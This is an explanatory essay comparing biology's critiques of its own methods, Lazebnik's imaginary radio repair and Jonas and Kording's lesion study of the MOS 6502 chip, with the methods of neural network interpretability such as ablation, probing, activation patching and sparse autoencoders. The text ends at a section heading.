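# Can a Biologist Fix a Radio? Biology's Critiques of Its Own Methods and What They Mean for Neural Network Interpretability

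## What a mechanistic explanation is, and the methods in question

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. (Neural networks are the kind of program behind chatbots.) Many of its methods closely resemble those used in biology. Researchers disable parts of a network to see what fails, as geneticists do with genes, and record the activity inside it, as neuroscientists do with brains.

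The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) argued in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* that his field's methods would not be enough to repair one. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran standard neuroscience analyses on a simulated chip and did not get a satisfying account of how it computes. If interpretability researchers use the same kinds of methods, the same doubts apply to their work unless there is a relevant difference. To judge whether there is, we need to know what an explanation must contain and what each method does.

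### Describing a system and explaining it

Since the 1990s, philosophers of science have tried to define what biologists mean by a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many now accept a minimal definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, organised in a particular way, are responsible for it. A mechanistic explanation then describes how a system's parts, their operations and their organisation produce its behaviour.

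Even this minimal definition rules out much of what scientists collect. The periodic table is not a mechanism, because it only sorts the elements. Neither is a jigsaw puzzle, whose pieces are arranged in space but do nothing to one another. A correlation is not a mechanism either, though a mechanism might explain it. Anyone looking for a mechanism will want catalogues, maps and correlations, but adding more of them does not by itself produce an explanation.

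Accurate prediction is not enough either. The gas law predicts that a heated balloon will expand, but it leaves out the cause, which is that the molecules inside speed up and strike the balloon's skin harder. Philosophers call a model "phenomenal" if it relates a mechanism's inputs to its outputs but omits the causes in between. An account can also fail by describing parts and interactions that could produce the behaviour but are not how this system produces it. Such a "how-possibly" account can look as good on paper as a "how-actually" account, which describes the parts and interactions that do produce the behaviour.

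Removing a part to see what breaks is a legitimate experiment, and so are stimulating a part and watching it while the system runs. The problem is what people conclude from the results. "The cell needs this protein to divide" can be true and useful to know, but "needs" doesn't explain how the protein contributes to division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about "activate" and "inhibit", which often stand in for a process that nobody has yet discovered.

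### Three standards of understanding, tried on a cash register

Jonas and Kording mention three standards for judging whether someone has filled the gaps: being able to repair the system, to replace one of its parts with a synthetic one, and to describe it at the three levels that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished. A supermarket cash register is simple enough to try all three on. Marr used this example himself, so his levels come first.

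In *Vision* (1982), Marr began by explaining what a cash register does and why. It adds rather than multiplies because shoppers and shopkeepers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods does not matter, that two piles cost the same whether paid for together or separately, and that a refund cancels a purchase. Marr pointed out that these conditions define addition. He called this the computational level. The next level down is representation and algorithm. The register might hold prices as decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry a one whenever a column comes to more than 9, or it might convert the prices to binary, add them and convert the result back. The lowest level is the physical implementation, which could be wheels or transistors. A child adding with a pencil may be following the same algorithm as the machine on very different hardware.

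The levels constrain one another only loosely, so an answer at one leaves the others largely open. The number three is not essential, since Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had counted four. His point was that studying the hardware would not by itself explain the other levels. He thought that studying only neurons to understand perception was like studying only feathers to understand flight, because without aerodynamics one cannot see why feathers have the shape they do.

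If the register breaks, it might add 27 and 15 to get 32 but still add 21 and 15 correctly. Someone who knows the algorithm will notice that the wrong total is short by exactly ten and that only that sum involved a carry, so they will check the part that carries the one from the units column to the tens. Someone who has only a list of parts will have to hope that the faulty one is visibly damaged. Repair is therefore a good test of understanding only when the fault is hidden and the repairer can't simply replace the whole circuit board.

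Replacement asks for something more exact. Jonas and Kording describe it as knowing a part's inputs, outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that an entirely synthetic component could take its place. For one column of the register, the inputs are two digits, a and b, and an incoming carry, c, which is 0 or 1. The outputs are

- the digit to display: the remainder when a + b + c is divided by 10;
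- the outgoing carry: 1 if a + b + c is at least 10, and 0 otherwise.

Anything that follows these two rules will fit. A printed table with 200 entries (10 × 10 × 2) would work, and an observer could compile it without learning what was inside the original part. So a successful replacement shows that we understand what the part does in the machine, but not necessarily how it works inside.

An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another, so it matters which one a critic is using. Lazebnik judges an explanation by whether it lets someone repair the system. Jonas and Kording wanted an explanation closer to Marr's, like the layered account that electrical engineering students learn, which runs from logical operations down to transistors.

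### What a neural network is

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are the *weights*. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its incoming connections, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed, simple function. For two inputs, that is

activity = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b),

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ the weights, and b a constant offset. The function f might, for instance, turn negative sums into zero and leave positive ones alone. The result is the unit's *activity*, or activation, which becomes an input to further units, usually in the next layer. Language models also contain attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. The weights stay fixed while a finished network runs; the activity changes with every input.

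Training sets a neural network's weights automatically. It starts from random values, runs the network on examples, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and then repeats the process. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. One of their examples is a small network trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than carrying as a person might. In Marr's terms, researchers already knew the computation, but they discovered the algorithm only after training, and it surprised them.

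Anyone who has a copy of a network can read every weight, record every activity and rerun it as often as they like with any part changed. Interpretability researchers still lack an account of what the numbers do, and they differ a little on what such an account should be good for. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand, which is Marr's middle level. Sharkey and colleagues come closer to the repairman's standard by defining understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

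### The methods under dispute

The bluntest method is the *lesion*, which means disabling a part to see what stops working. Neural network researchers usually call this ablation, and geneticists call it a knockout. In a network, it can mean setting a unit's activity to zero, or to its average over many inputs, since the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero. Disabling the register's carry makes some sums go wrong, but cutting its power cord ruins them all, even though the cord does no arithmetic. Living systems also adjust to damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, whereas birds with permanent damage to that region recover. Something similar happens much faster in neural networks, where later components can partly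 make up for the loss of an ablated attention head.

*Tuning* is how strongly one unit's activity varies with some property of the input or output. The term comes from neuroscience, where a tuning curve might plot a neuron's firing rate against the angle of a bar on a screen. Researchers have found units in image networks that respond to curves in much the same way. Tuning is a correlation, so it doesn't establish what a unit's function is. For example, the wheel that counts tens of dollars in a cash register may turn mostly when customers buy wine, even though it doesn't detect wine.

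A *probe* looks for information spread over many units. The researcher records a network's activity on inputs with known labels (sentences marked for grammar, say), trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activity, and then tests it on new inputs. Neuroscientists call their version decoding. Success shows that the activity contains the information, not that the network uses it. With the register, for example, a probe could learn to tell from the last wheel whether a total is odd or even, with perfect accuracy, although nothing in the machine uses that fact. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people then categorised it.

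*Activation patching* is designed to test whether a network uses the information a component carries. In the first of three runs, the network processes a clean input and gets the right answer, while the researcher saves its internal activity. In the second, it processes a corrupted input and gets a different answer. In the third, it processes the corrupted input again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activity with the saved value from the clean run. If this wholly or partly restores the right answer, the component carried information that mattered to it. Suppose the clean sum on a working register is 27 + 15 = 42 and the corrupted one is 21 + 15 = 36. If the researcher copies only the state of the carry from the clean run into the corrupted one, the register shows 46. The tens digit changes to its clean value while the units digit stays the same, which is much more informative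 than the result of a lesion. The closest equivalent in biology is perhaps the rescue experiment, in which a geneticist puts a working gene back into a mutant and checks whether the defect goes away.

All of these require the researcher to have picked a part. But single units often make poor parts, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often look for *features* instead: directions or patterns in a network's activity that they take to stand for something. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network for finding them. It learns to rewrite each snapshot of activity, x, as a weighted sum of entries from a dictionary,

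x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where each d is a direction and its f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards two things, an accurate reconstruction and having nearly all the f's equal to zero, in the hope that the few that remain will mean something to a person. The neuroscientific relative is dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many neurons by a handful of underlying signals. Interpretability researchers used such techniques as well, and largely moved on because these cannot find more directions than the activity has dimensions, whereas many researchers suspect that networks pack in far more features than that. Sharkey and colleagues note a limitation that matters for any talk of mechanisms. The autoencoder breaks down the activity, and it is the weights that turn one pattern of activity into the next.

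Of the items on this list, a *circuit* comes closest to an actual explanation. It is a set of connected components, such as units, attention heads or features, that researchers claim carries out one computation. They usually find it by patching or ablating many components and keeping those that make a difference. It corresponds to the neuroscientist's wiring diagram and the cell biologist's pathway chart. How much a circuit explains depends on what researchers can say about each arrow in the diagram. Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component matters, saying which operation it performs, and showing how the operations depend on one another. A diagram of components that all matter may establish only the first of these.

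### Trying a method on a system someone already understands

When a team uses these methods to explain how a brain or a large network works, it is hard to check whether the explanation is right. Both critiques get around this by testing the methods on a problem whose solution is already known, advice Lazebnik credits to his high school mathematics teacher. Jonas and Kording reasoned that engineers thoroughly understand many complicated devices, so one can run the methods on such a device and compare the results with the *ground truth*, meaning the correct account of how the system works, known independently of the method under test. For example, a team that had never seen the cash register could study it with these methods. If the team came back with a list of indispensable wheels and several tuning curves but no notion of carrying, we could tell that something was wrong with its approach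 without needing a theory of explanation.

Researchers can also test a method on a system that certainly lacks the mechanism it is meant to find. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that a standard analysis of the time picked out "active" regions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for the false positives this produces. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks, replacing the salmon with a *null model*, for example a network of the same design with random weights, which has not learned anything. A method that produces an equally convincing explanation for the random network has not been shown to detect what the trained network learned.

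An explanation that passes both tests may still not be *identifiable*, meaning that the available observations and experiments may not single it out. Till receipts can't show whether a register calculates in decimal or binary, because both kinds print the same totals, so someone has to open the case. Even interventions can mislead. If a register had two carry mechanisms working in parallel, removing either one would change nothing, and a careless experimenter would conclude that neither matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this kind of redundancy as a central difficulty for causal methods in neural networks and proposes more targeted interventions as the remedy.

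Results from a known system are a guide to an unknown one only insofar as the two are alike in whatever made the method work or fail. Jonas and Kording reasonably ask why anyone should expect a method to work on a brain if it fails on a simple processor. They also concede that brains and processors differ in many ways and that one should be sceptical about generalising between them. A method might fail on the processor because of some quirk that the brain does not share. Similarly, a technique that recovers the algorithm of a tiny, purpose-built network may do so only because the network is tiny.

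## Lazebnik's argument that biologists could not fix a radio

Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. As a new assistant professor, he worried that the field was moving so fast that nothing would be left for him to discover. An older colleague, David Papermaster, told him not to worry because he had seen several fields go through the same stages. At first, a few people work at leisure on an obscure problem. Then a surprising discovery attracts money and many more researchers, and for a while clear models seem to explain everything and point to future drugs. Later the models and most of the drugs fail, but researchers keep publishing papers. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik describes this last stage as the paradox that "the more facts we learn the less we understand the process we study".

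By 2002, when the journal *Cancer Cell* published the essay, apoptosis researchers were producing about 10,000 papers a year. Lazebnik saw the same thing happening in research on single molecules. More than 23,000 publications had discussed p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, and its function seemed to be getting more mysterious. But these numbers measure effort, and he had no comparable measure of understanding. Researchers may also feel more confused because they have discovered that their early models were too simple.

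Another senior biologist, Joe Gall, was more reassuring, telling him that something new always comes along to end a period of stagnation. Biologists had studied cell death in the nineteenth century and forgotten about it, then returned to it a century later, publishing some 60,000 studies in a decade. But the paradox seemed so general that Lazebnik suspected a common flaw in how biologists approach problems. To find it, he followed his old teacher's advice and picked a problem with a known solution, fixing a broken transistor radio his wife had brought from Russia.

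### The imaginary study

A radio resembles a signalling pathway in a cell in that both turn one kind of signal into another, in the radio's case electromagnetic waves into sound. Lazebnik's radio had about a hundred components, roughly as many as there are molecules in a reasonably complex pathway. Since most biologists pay little attention to physics, he assumed they would know only that the radio was a box that should play music.

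Lazebnik's biologists first get a grant to buy a large supply of identical working radios. They open them and sort the parts by appearance, into categories such as square metal objects, round bright objects with two legs, and round objects with three legs. They change the parts' colours, which slightly affects the sound and leads to many publications. Then they remove parts one at a time. Others shoot the radios with metal particles and look for damage in the ones that malfunction, much as geneticists cause random mutations and study the abnormal mutants.

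A lucky postdoc finds that the music stops when a certain wire is removed. The wire matters because it is the only link between the radio and a long, extendable metal object, which the biologists name the Most Important Component, or Mic. They establish that a longer Mic works better. Then a graduate student in another laboratory finds a graphite object whose length hardly matters, shows that the radio can play without Mic, and names the new part the Really Important Component, or Ric. The two camps argue, and more data worsens the dispute because some radios need Mic while others, apparently identical, need Ric. Eventually somebody discovers a switch that determines which part the radio needs, and this switch becomes the Undoubtedly Most Important Component.

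Lazebnik leaves the reader to work out what these parts are. Presumably Mic is the telescopic aerial for FM, Ric is the rod-shaped aerial inside the case for AM, and the switch selects the band. If so, every experimental result in the story is right. A radio set to FM does need its telescopic aerial, for example. The biologists go wrong by asking which aerial is more important, when the radio has two ways of receiving a signal and uses one at a time.

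Then many biologists remove each component in turn. Others crush radios into small pieces and take components that end up on the same piece to be interacting, though they might only be neighbours on the circuit board. Still others cut the connections, singly and in combination. The biologists end up with a complete catalogue of the parts, a map of the connections, and a record of what happens when any part or combination of parts is missing.

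### A burnt part and a mistuned part

Lazebnik then says that all this information would sometimes help biologists repair the radio. If a cylinder that is red in working radios is black in the broken one and smells of burnt paint, they can replace it with a red one. He thinks successes like this explain why the pharmaceutical industry keeps asking biologists for "a target", meaning a malfunctioning part that is solely responsible for a disease.

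But his radio also had adjustable components, and he says all cells have them too. If several of these components are out of adjustment, biologists can't tell from how they look or how they are connected. He compares the biologists' chances of repairing such a radio to a monkey's chances of typing a poem by Burns.

The essay has no worked example, but it is easy to supply one as an illustration. A radio can select a station with a coil and a capacitor connected together. The pair responds most strongly at one frequency,

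f = 1/(2π√(LC)),

where L is the inductance of the coil and C the capacitance of the capacitor. With a coil of 200 microhenries and a capacitor of 127 picofarads, f is about 999 kHz, which is close enough to pick up a station at 1,000 kHz. Now suppose that the capacitor is 10% too large. The frequency drops to about 952 kHz. AM stations are usually 9 or 10 kHz apart, so the radio is now tuned about five channels away and has lost the station.

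The biologists' catalogue does not help them find this fault. The capacitor looks normal and has the right connections. The radio goes silent if they remove either the capacitor or the coil, so they can correctly conclude that both parts are essential, but both are also essential in a working radio. The fault is a wrong quantity, which removing parts cannot reveal because it only shows whether the radio works without them.

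It may not be clear which part is at fault. The frequency depends only on L multiplied by C, so a coil that was 10% too large would have had the same effect. A smaller coil, of about 182 microhenries, would also fix the radio with the oversized capacitor still in place. And if the coil and the capacitor are each only 5% too large, the frequency falls to about 951 kHz.

Biologists could fix a radio with a single bad capacitor by swapping in parts from working radios, and they would find the fault within a hundred swaps. But Lazebnik specified several mistuned components. When the coil and capacitor are both 5% too large, replacing one of them brings the frequency only to about 975 kHz, still well off the station. A biologist who puts the old part back after each failed swap will decide that both parts are fine. Trying combinations soon becomes hopeless, because a hundred components make 4,950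 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Leaving every new part in would work eventually, but mostly by rebuilding the radio from replacement parts.

The biologists might also turn each adjusting screw while listening for music. This needs no formula, and with one or two screws it could well succeed. So Lazebnik is best read as claiming that the biologists could not work out from their catalogue, however complete, which way to turn a screw or how far.

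In Lazebnik's story, removing a part from a radio reveals too little. The psychologist Richard Gregory also used a radio, in the 2006 recording *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, to argue that removing a part can suggest something false. A radio with a part missing may start to howl, but it doesn't follow that the part was there to suppress howling. The radio is now a different system, in which all the other parts work differently because their surroundings have changed. Gregory had first made this argument decades earlier, at a meeting on what later became artificial intelligence, about neurologists who inferred what a piece of brain does from the symptoms of losing it.

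### The missing language

Lazebnik was nearly certain that an engineer, "or even a trained repairman", could fix the radio. He attributed the engineer's advantage to language. Biologists draw diagrams with a favourite protein in the middle and two-way arrows to everything else, and he thought their prose was as vague as a stock market analyst's. In his example, a "balance" between proteins that promote cell death and proteins that prevent it "appears to control the cell viability". The sentence doesn't specify how far the balance would have to shift before a cell died, so hardly any measurement could contradict it.

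Engineers draw circuits according to fixed rules, so anyone with the training reads a diagram the same way. An engineer can recognise familiar modules, such as an amplifier, in the diagram of a device they have never seen. The diagram also includes the quantities that matter, such as a capacitor's capacitance, and leaves out its colour and size. In the tuning example, an engineer who reads "200 µH" beside the coil and "127 pF" beside the capacitor can calculate the frequency the radio should be tuned to, which would be impossible from an arrow marked "activates".

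This is also how Lazebnik explained the paradox. People can keep only so many variables in their heads, and understanding a system with more parts than that takes either formal tools or a genius. Engineering needs few geniuses because its formal language lets many ordinary people combine their work. In biology, each new fact adds another arrow to the diagram. Without a way to calculate the arrows' combined effect, biologists can learn more of them and become less able to predict what the system will do.

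Lazebnik knew the idea was not new. Ludwig von Bertalanffy had proposed a general theory of systems, including living organisms, some 60 years earlier, and by 2002 systems biology was growing quickly. Several notations for drawing biological networks already existed, but Lazebnik objected that they were not quantitative. Others, meant for modelling, were too new to judge. He hoped for something like BASIC, a programming language that was poorly suited to complex problems but made beginners comfortable with programming.

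### The objections Lazebnik expected

Lazebnik had two replies to the many biologists who would say that cells are too complex for an engineer's methods. First, a method that works poorly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one. Second, complexity depends partly on who is looking, since the inside of his radio would overwhelm an average biologist but an engineer would understand it easily. He pointed out that engineers design and test whole aircraft on computers.

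Lazebnik's point about simple systems is a good argument against relying on knockouts, but it doesn't show that engineering methods would work on cells. His aircraft example is weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers chose the aircraft's parts and knew their properties before they simulated anything. Some of a cell's apparent complexity may well disappear once biologists have better tools, but it is a stronger claim that nearly all of it will.

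Others would say that cells are fundamentally different from machines. Lazebnik called this the "urea syndrome". Chemists once believed that only a vital force in living things could produce organic chemicals, and were shocked when one of them made urea from inorganic materials. He complained that people who believe cells are special usually don't say what makes them special.

*The Organism as a System*, a paper on the ideas of the biologist Paul Weiss, contrasts a machine, whose fixed architecture performs predetermined functions, with a cell, which constantly exchanges its materials and rebuilds its own architecture as demands on it change. If the rest of the cell reorganises itself when a part is removed, knockout results will be even harder to interpret. The cell's changing architecture is also a problem for Lazebnik's remedy, because an ordinary circuit diagram shows parts that stay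 in place and keep the same properties.

Lazebnik argued that without a formal description of cells, biologists may never find out what they need to know. He was replying to the objection that they know too little about cells to analyse them as engineers would. Biochemists used to measure rates and concentrations and compare them with calculated values. When the values differed, the biochemists knew something was missing from their description, and looking for it led them to new enzymes.

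This seems to be his best reply, and it applies to the radio too. Suppose the coil and the capacitor both measure what they should, but the circuit still resonates at 952 kHz. According to the formula, there must be about 13 picofarads of capacitance that nobody has noticed. A biologist with a list of essential parts would have no reason to look for it.

Lazebnik also answers an objection that he says people usually raise in private, that biologists who can make a living from experiments have no reason to learn formal methods. He replies that these methods would make research more productive and might arrive sooner than experimenters expect. His example of such a fast change is the switch from slides to PowerPoint, which put some graphic designers out of work.

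### Is a language what the biologists lack?

Lazebnik invented both the biologists' failure to fix the radio and the engineer's success, and he conceded that he might have exaggerated "a bit" how powerless purely experimental methods are. His biologists are less resourceful than real ones. They never measure a voltage or follow a signal through a working radio, so the story is no evidence about what they would have learned by doing so.

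The real radio stayed broken, and Lazebnik joked in a caption that this was partly because he had lost its circuit diagram. The joke raises a difficulty for his argument, because someone can know the language of electronics without having the diagram of a particular radio. If no diagram exists, somebody has to do experiments to work out what the parts are, how they connect and what their values are, though a good notation may help them decide what to measure.

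Rasmussen (1969), in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, described experiments that show how repairmen actually work. Electronics technicians with a reputation for being good at finding faults thought aloud into a tape recorder while they looked for faults in oscilloscopes, television sets and other instruments. In thirty cases, they generally used the symptoms on the screen only to decide which subsystem to look at. Then they followed a routine, replacing vacuum tubes and comparing voltages or waveforms with the normal ones. They did not often reason from how the circuit worked. Even when the experimenters had planted a fault with an obvious short cut, the technicians found it by their standard methods.

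Rasmussen called these conclusions very premature, and thirty cases from one group of technicians are limited evidence. Still, they suggest that a trained repairman relies less on the theory of electronics than Lazebnik supposed, and more on knowing what is normal for working equipment. Lazebnik's biologists could have learned what was normal by measuring their many working radios. But the technicians took some of their normal values from diagrams drawn by people who knew the language. Perhaps only a few people need to understand the radio thoroughly, if they leave good instructions for everyone else.

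Biologists have since developed standard languages, including some of the kind Lazebnik wanted. *Specifications of standards in systems and synthetic biology* lists the 2024 versions of standards including a graphical notation for drawing biological networks and a format for computer-readable models. *Promoting Coordinated Development of Community-Based Information Standards for Modeling in Biology* mentions that some biological processes have too many possible states to draw in detail. For instance, a protein with ten sites that can each be on or off has 1,024 states. Radio engineers rarely face this difficulty. Having a notation has also not been enough to make diagrams clear. In *Quick tips for creating effective and impactful biological pathways*, Touré, Le Novère and colleagues (2018) wrote that the maps in journals still depended on long legends or, more often, on the reader's own interpretation.

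Someone can know the language engineers use to describe circuits and still not understand a particular circuit. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, published in the same year as Lazebnik's essay, describes circuits that a computer program evolved without a human designer. The program connected ten transistors in different ways through a board of electronic switches, measured what each circuit did, and combined and altered the most successful ones. The goal was a circuit that oscillated steadily at 25 kHz without the capacitors engineers normally use for timing. Ten of the twenty runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target frequency.

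The engineers then struggled to find out how these circuits worked. When they replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. The circuits did not oscillate at all in simulation, even with all the stray capacitance the engineers expected the physical parts to have. Some of the real circuits stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Other circuits had scored well without oscillating steadily, and Bird and Layzell concluded that the program had accidentally built radios, which used the metal tracks of the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers and then amplified them.

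Ten transistors are far fewer than the hundred components in Lazebnik's radio, and these investigators had the training that his biologists lacked. A circuit diagram is useful because designers make sure that parts behave within set limits and affect one another mainly through the connections drawn. Trial and selection ensures neither. Cells and trained neural networks also arose without a designer choosing each part, so the usual kind of diagram might leave out something essential.

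The engineers' language was still of some use. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was attached. He suspected that current was leaking through the oscilloscope to ground, and when he added a resistance to a simulation to represent it, the simulated circuit worked. Bird and Layzell took this as confirming the oscilloscope's role, but Layzell had to suspect the oscilloscope before he could include it in the simulation.

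Schultz (2023), an engineer turned microbiologist, argues in *mSphere of Influence* that these experiments give reason to think biology will need a new language, not just a borrowed one. He also notes that when their usual tools failed, the engineers unplugged things at random, much like the biologists in Lazebnik's story. Once they realised the circuit was a radio, they quickly found all its parts. They had always known the notation, but they had been wrong about what the circuit was doing, which is the question at Marr's top level.

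## Neuroscience methods tested on a simulated microprocessor

Lazebnik's study of a radio was imaginary, but Jonas and Kording actually ran a similar one. They applied the methods of neuroscience to a computer chip because they thought a radio was too simple to stand in for a nervous system.

Neuroscientists had a practical reason to want such a test. They were recording from more and more neurons at once, and American funding programmes were aiming for a million. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a circular problem in which researchers needed the data to find out whether their analysis algorithms were useful, but had to test the algorithms to know whether the data would be worth collecting. A simulated chip provides as much data as researchers want, and people already know how it works.

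### Brown's tale of the computer

Brown (2014) had already imagined a similar exercise in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, in which several neuroscientists come across a computer and try to explain it, each with the tools of their own speciality. One puts a cap of electrodes on the motherboard and finds more high-frequency activity around the disk controller whenever the disk is busy. Others build a heat camera and discover that arithmetic warms up part of the processor, and later that opening a file involves a whole network of regions. A neurophysiologist pushes an electrode into the processor, finds a spot that responds weakly to certain numbers, and announces the discovery of a number area. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few with bad video, and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card.

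Brown's researchers compare 25 healthy computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, and learn to diagnose a broken controller from its activity. This has some value by Lazebnik's standard, since diagnosis is a large part of repair, but the researchers still can't explain how a computer works.

Lazebnik thought that biologists lacked a formal language, but Brown pointed out that neuroscience already had many mathematical models, from equations for a single neuron's impulse to simulations of large parts of the brain. Brown thought the field lacked a shared framework like engineers' circuit theory, and experimenters who knew the models well enough to test them. He wanted experimenters to start with a mechanism that might explain an effect and then try to prove that explanation wrong.

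*Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) describes the microprocessor study as Brown's thought experiment put into practice. The two use many of the same methods, but Brown could choose what his imagined neuroscientists would find.

### The chip and its correct explanation

The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I. The Atari games console used a nearly identical version. The Visual6502 group had removed the casing from several chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the wiring, partly with software and partly by hand. They found 3,510 transistors that act as switches, in which the voltage on one terminal determines whether current can flow between the other two. They also inferred 1,018 simpler transistors, which hold wires at a high voltage until a switch pulls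 them down, but the analyses cover only the 3,510 switches.

The group used this wiring diagram to build a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran an optimised version at 1,000 clock cycles a second, about a thousandth of the real chip's speed. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated only ten seconds of each game as it started up, and nobody played, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls. They dropped a fourth game, Asteroids, because it did not reliably produce a picture.

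Most computer science students learn what a correct explanation of the chip looks like. A game is a long list of instructions stored in memory. The processor fetches an instruction, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. These parts include the registers, which each hold one byte (eight binary digits), and the arithmetic logic unit, which adds and subtracts. The result goes back to a register or to memory, and the processor fetches the next instruction.

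Each part has its own explanation one level down. The arithmetic logic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which consists of adders for single digits. A one-bit adder does for binary digits what one column of the cash register did for decimal ones. It takes two digits, a and b, and an incoming carry, c, and produces

- a sum digit: 1 if an odd number of a, b and c are 1, and 0 otherwise;
- an outgoing carry: 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1, and 0 otherwise.

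The adder consists of logic gates, which perform operations such as AND (the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1), and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped that the methods would at least guide them towards this hierarchy. They set no numerical threshold for success, so they used their own judgement to decide how much closer each method brought them.

### Sorting transistors by their wiring

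They first analyzed the wiring, using a method they had published in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014). It sorts the cells of a nervous system into types according to how they connect. In the model, the chance of a connection between two cells depends on their types and the distance between them, and a computer searches for the set of types that best explains the actual wiring. A transistor has three terminals, so for the chip they fitted six kinds of connection at once, such as from the first terminal of one transistor to the second terminal of another. They ran the method on the region that contains three of the registers.

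The resulting types made sense. One contained transistors that follow the clock and store a digit. Two others contained mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled whether the registers read from or wrote to a shared set of wires. In 2014 Jonas and Kording presented this as a success, because a computer architect would recognise the types. In 2017 they showed the same result but called it "superficially impressive" and said that it left them nowhere near understanding the processor.

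Both verdicts are defensible, because the first was about whether the types were real and the second about whether they explained anything. But the authors could name the types only because they had the original schematics. Otherwise they would have had only a map of repeating patterns. The types also differ only in where their transistors sit in the circuit, since all 3,510 transistors are the same kind of device.

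The simulation depended on the wiring diagram. A complete diagram and the behaviour of a single transistor were enough to reproduce the whole chip. This more than satisfies the replacement standard, but someone could build the simulator without knowing that the chip contains an adder. A wiring diagram of a brain would not yet make such a simulation possible, because neuroscientists can't measure how each neuron and connection transforms its signals.

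### Disabling transistors one at a time

Jonas and Kording then disabled every transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started.

| Result of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The numbers add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

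Disabling any one of 186 transistors stopped only one of the three games. A neuroscientist who found a brain region that was necessary for one task but not for two others might call it the region for that task. Jonas and Kording apply this reasoning to the chip and suggest, ironically, that there might be a Donkey Kong transistor. Their 2016 draft said one could conclude that such transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game. They changed this to "uniquely necessary" in the published version, which is better because a lesion tests only whether a part is necessary.

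They then call the finding "grossly misleading". The chip came out in 1975 and Donkey Kong in 1981, so the chip's designers cannot have included a transistor for the game. The transistors carry out simple operations that any program might use.

A part that serves every program can still matter to only one, as a made-up example with a one-bit adder shows. Suppose program A computes 1 + 1 and program B computes 1 + 0, both with no incoming carry. The adder writes its answer as two digits, the carry followed by the sum digit, so 1 + 1 gives 10 (binary for two) and 1 + 0 gives 01. Now suppose the gate that produces the carry gets stuck.

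| State of the carry gate | Program A (1 + 1) | Program B (1 + 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 10, correct | 01, correct |
| Stuck at 0 | 00, wrong | 01, correct |
| Stuck at 1 | 10, correct | 11, wrong |

An experimenter will conclude that the gate is specific to program A if the lesion leaves its output stuck at 0, and to program B if the lesion leaves it stuck at 1. But in both programs the gate works out whether there is a carry. Each program uses only one row of the gate's truth table (the list of its outputs for every combination of inputs), so a program fails only if the lesion changes the output in that row.

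The kind of lesion therefore matters. The paper's results section describes removing transistors, but its methods section describes forcing each one permanently on, which does different damage. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. In a chip of this type, it has two transistors in a row between the output and the ground. If one is stuck on, the gate ignores that transistor's input and still responds to the other. If one is missing, nothing can pull the output down, so it stays at 1 whatever the inputs are. Removing the transistors might have produced a different set of "Donkey Kong transistors".

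The measure of success was also crude. A game passed if the system drew its first frame, so a fault that ruined the scoring or crashed the game later would not have counted. The test therefore does not show that the 1,565 "harmless" transistors are unnecessary.

People who study lesions already know this. NOI Group's *Ed Yong in The Atlantic* quotes the neuroscientist Steve Fleming, who learned a version of Gregory's warning about the howling radio as an undergraduate. The warning still applies to the chip, even though researchers made every possible single lesion, with no damage to neighbouring parts and no recovery afterwards.

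### Transistors that look like neurons

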